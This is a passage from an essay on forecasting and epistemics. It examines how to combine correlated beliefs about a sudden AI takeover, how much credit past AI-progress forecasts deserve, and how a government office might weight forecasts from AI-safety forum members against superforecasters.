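Lena can multiply her probabilities, but Hugo would be wrong to multiply his, because his three beliefs all depend on his view of intelligence. For him the whole scenario is nearly as likely as that view, so critics who multiply a believer's probabilities to show that a sudden takeover is far-fetched may be off by a factor of five. A good argument against that view would also undermine all three of Hugo's beliefs at once, while Lena would probably have to change her mind about each of hers separately.

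Hugo's calculation doesn't apply to a community whose members took the three beliefs as a set from the same source. Suppose a survey found that 41% of members hold all three beliefs and the rest hold none. The correlation between the beliefs would be perfect, but it would be a correlation between people's answers. It would show that someone who expects foom probably also expects a strike, not that foom would make a strike more likely. A person who gives each of the three a 41% chance, and sees no connection between them apart from the survey result, should put the chance of all three at 7%, as Lena does.

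A social link can justify a higher figure in one situation, when there is good reason to think that the source is either right about everything or wrong about everything. The source's reliability then connects the three beliefs in much the same way as Hugo's view of intelligence does. But this claim about the source would need its own evidence, such as earlier sets of predictions that succeeded or failed as a whole, and Yudkowsky's record is more mixed than that.

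Someone's separate probabilities for three beliefs don't determine their probability that all three are true. If they give 41% to each belief, their probability for all three could consistently be anything from 0% to 41%, so the only way to find out is to ask them for it directly.

### Counting successes

People who expect a takeover often point out that they were right about AI when others were wrong. Their correct predictions, like the number of people who hold this view, should count for less as evidence to the extent that they didn't reach their conclusions independently.

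In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared a year and a half of forecasts with what happened. He reports that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had also expected 23% on a programming test by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher thought AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054.

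Todd puts progress at 70–90% of the speed *AI 2027* described, which made it one of the most accurate forecasts in the comparison. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged their own forecast a little more strictly in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They calculated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised this to about 75% in July.

Some forecasts over shorter periods were fairly accurate. In a survey that the research group Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, most other medians were also fairly close, though the one for a test of hacking skill was 20 points too low.

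AI's performance in mathematics and programming, the length of tasks it can complete and company revenues all depend heavily on how fast AI improves in general, so someone who forecast all four correctly shouldn't be credited with four independent successes. Todd says a major reason his forecasts were low is that he didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who assumed the faster trend would continue got most of the questions right with that one assumption.

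Suppose a group with good judgement had a 70% chance of being right about the trend, and a group with ordinary judgement had a 50% chance. If we start with even odds that the safety researchers have good judgement, their being right about the trend raises the probability to 58%. Treating their record as four separate successes would raise it to 79%. Their record should count for even less if the researchers took their assumption about the trend from each other.

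The successful forecasts were also about rapid AI progress, which is a different question from takeover. Expecting rapid progress is related to expecting foom, but increased company spending can drive rapid progress for years without any explosive feedback. The speed of progress has little bearing on whether one AI will outgrow all the others, and almost none on whether it would attack. Company leaders did best of all in Todd's comparison, but that would be an odd reason to defer to them about takeover.

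The superforecasters' errors should be counted the same way. They underestimated AI on many tests, probably because they assumed that trends tend to slow down, so these errors count as a single failure on a question about speed.

### Combining forecasts in practice

Suppose a government office wants a probability for a sudden takeover, and asks forty people from AI-safety forums, who each say 40%, and ten superforecasters, who each say 1%. The simplest method is to average all fifty answers, using the logarithm of the odds so that the difference between 1% and 0.1% isn't lost. This gives 22%. If the office had happened to ask ten people from the forums and forty superforecasters, it would have got 2%.

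Grouping people first makes the result depend much less on who was easy to reach. The table assumes that *r* is 0.8 within each group, that the two groups' errors are independent of each other, and that individuals in both groups are equally reliable.

| Who answered | Everyone counts equally | Groups count by effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 40 from forums, 10 superforecasters | 22% | 8% |
| 10 from forums, 40 superforecasters | 2% | 7% |

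The discount lowers the estimate in one case and raises it in the other, so it isn't a way to dismiss believers. The office could reasonably give one group more weight if it had evidence that the group's members were better judges of this question. Goldman observed that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. He thought this was why a novice should trust biologists over creationists even if there were more creationists.

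Nobody knows the value of *r*, so the office should repeat the calculation with several values and publish the range. With *r* at 0.2 instead of 0.8, the first row of the table gives 10% instead of 8%. The exact value hardly matters here because it affects both groups. It matters much more to someone who multiplies the evidence from different people instead of averaging their answers. In Kahn's simulations, a method that treated forecasters as independent did as well as any when they were independent, but quickly got worse as he added forecasters with correlated errors. Someone who doesn't know how much evidence people share should therefore average their answers, even though this will be too cautious if the evidence is separate.

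The office's questions matter as much as its arithmetic. It should ask people for their independent impressions, their conditional probabilities, what they have read, and whom they trust, as would the study that could separate the two explanations. It should also ask for the probability that all three beliefs are true and for each person's main reasons, and collect the answers before people discuss them. People who name the same book or forecaster belong in the same group, whatever their job titles.

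If the office has time for only a few more interviews, it should look for people who would make different mistakes from the people it has already interviewed. A military historian or a factory engineer who spent a month studying the arguments could add more information than another hundred forum members. The office would have to pay for that month of study, because people who haven't studied the question may have independent opinions that add little information.

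Leading believers and sceptics should be especially careful when they count the people who agree with them. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) mentions the problem of the "ultimate yes-man", an adviser who only repeats what you already think. Hearing your own opinion repeated might make you more confident. People who have spent twenty years arguing that a takeover is coming, or that it isn't, will hear their opinion from many of those they persuaded, and should leave them out of the count.
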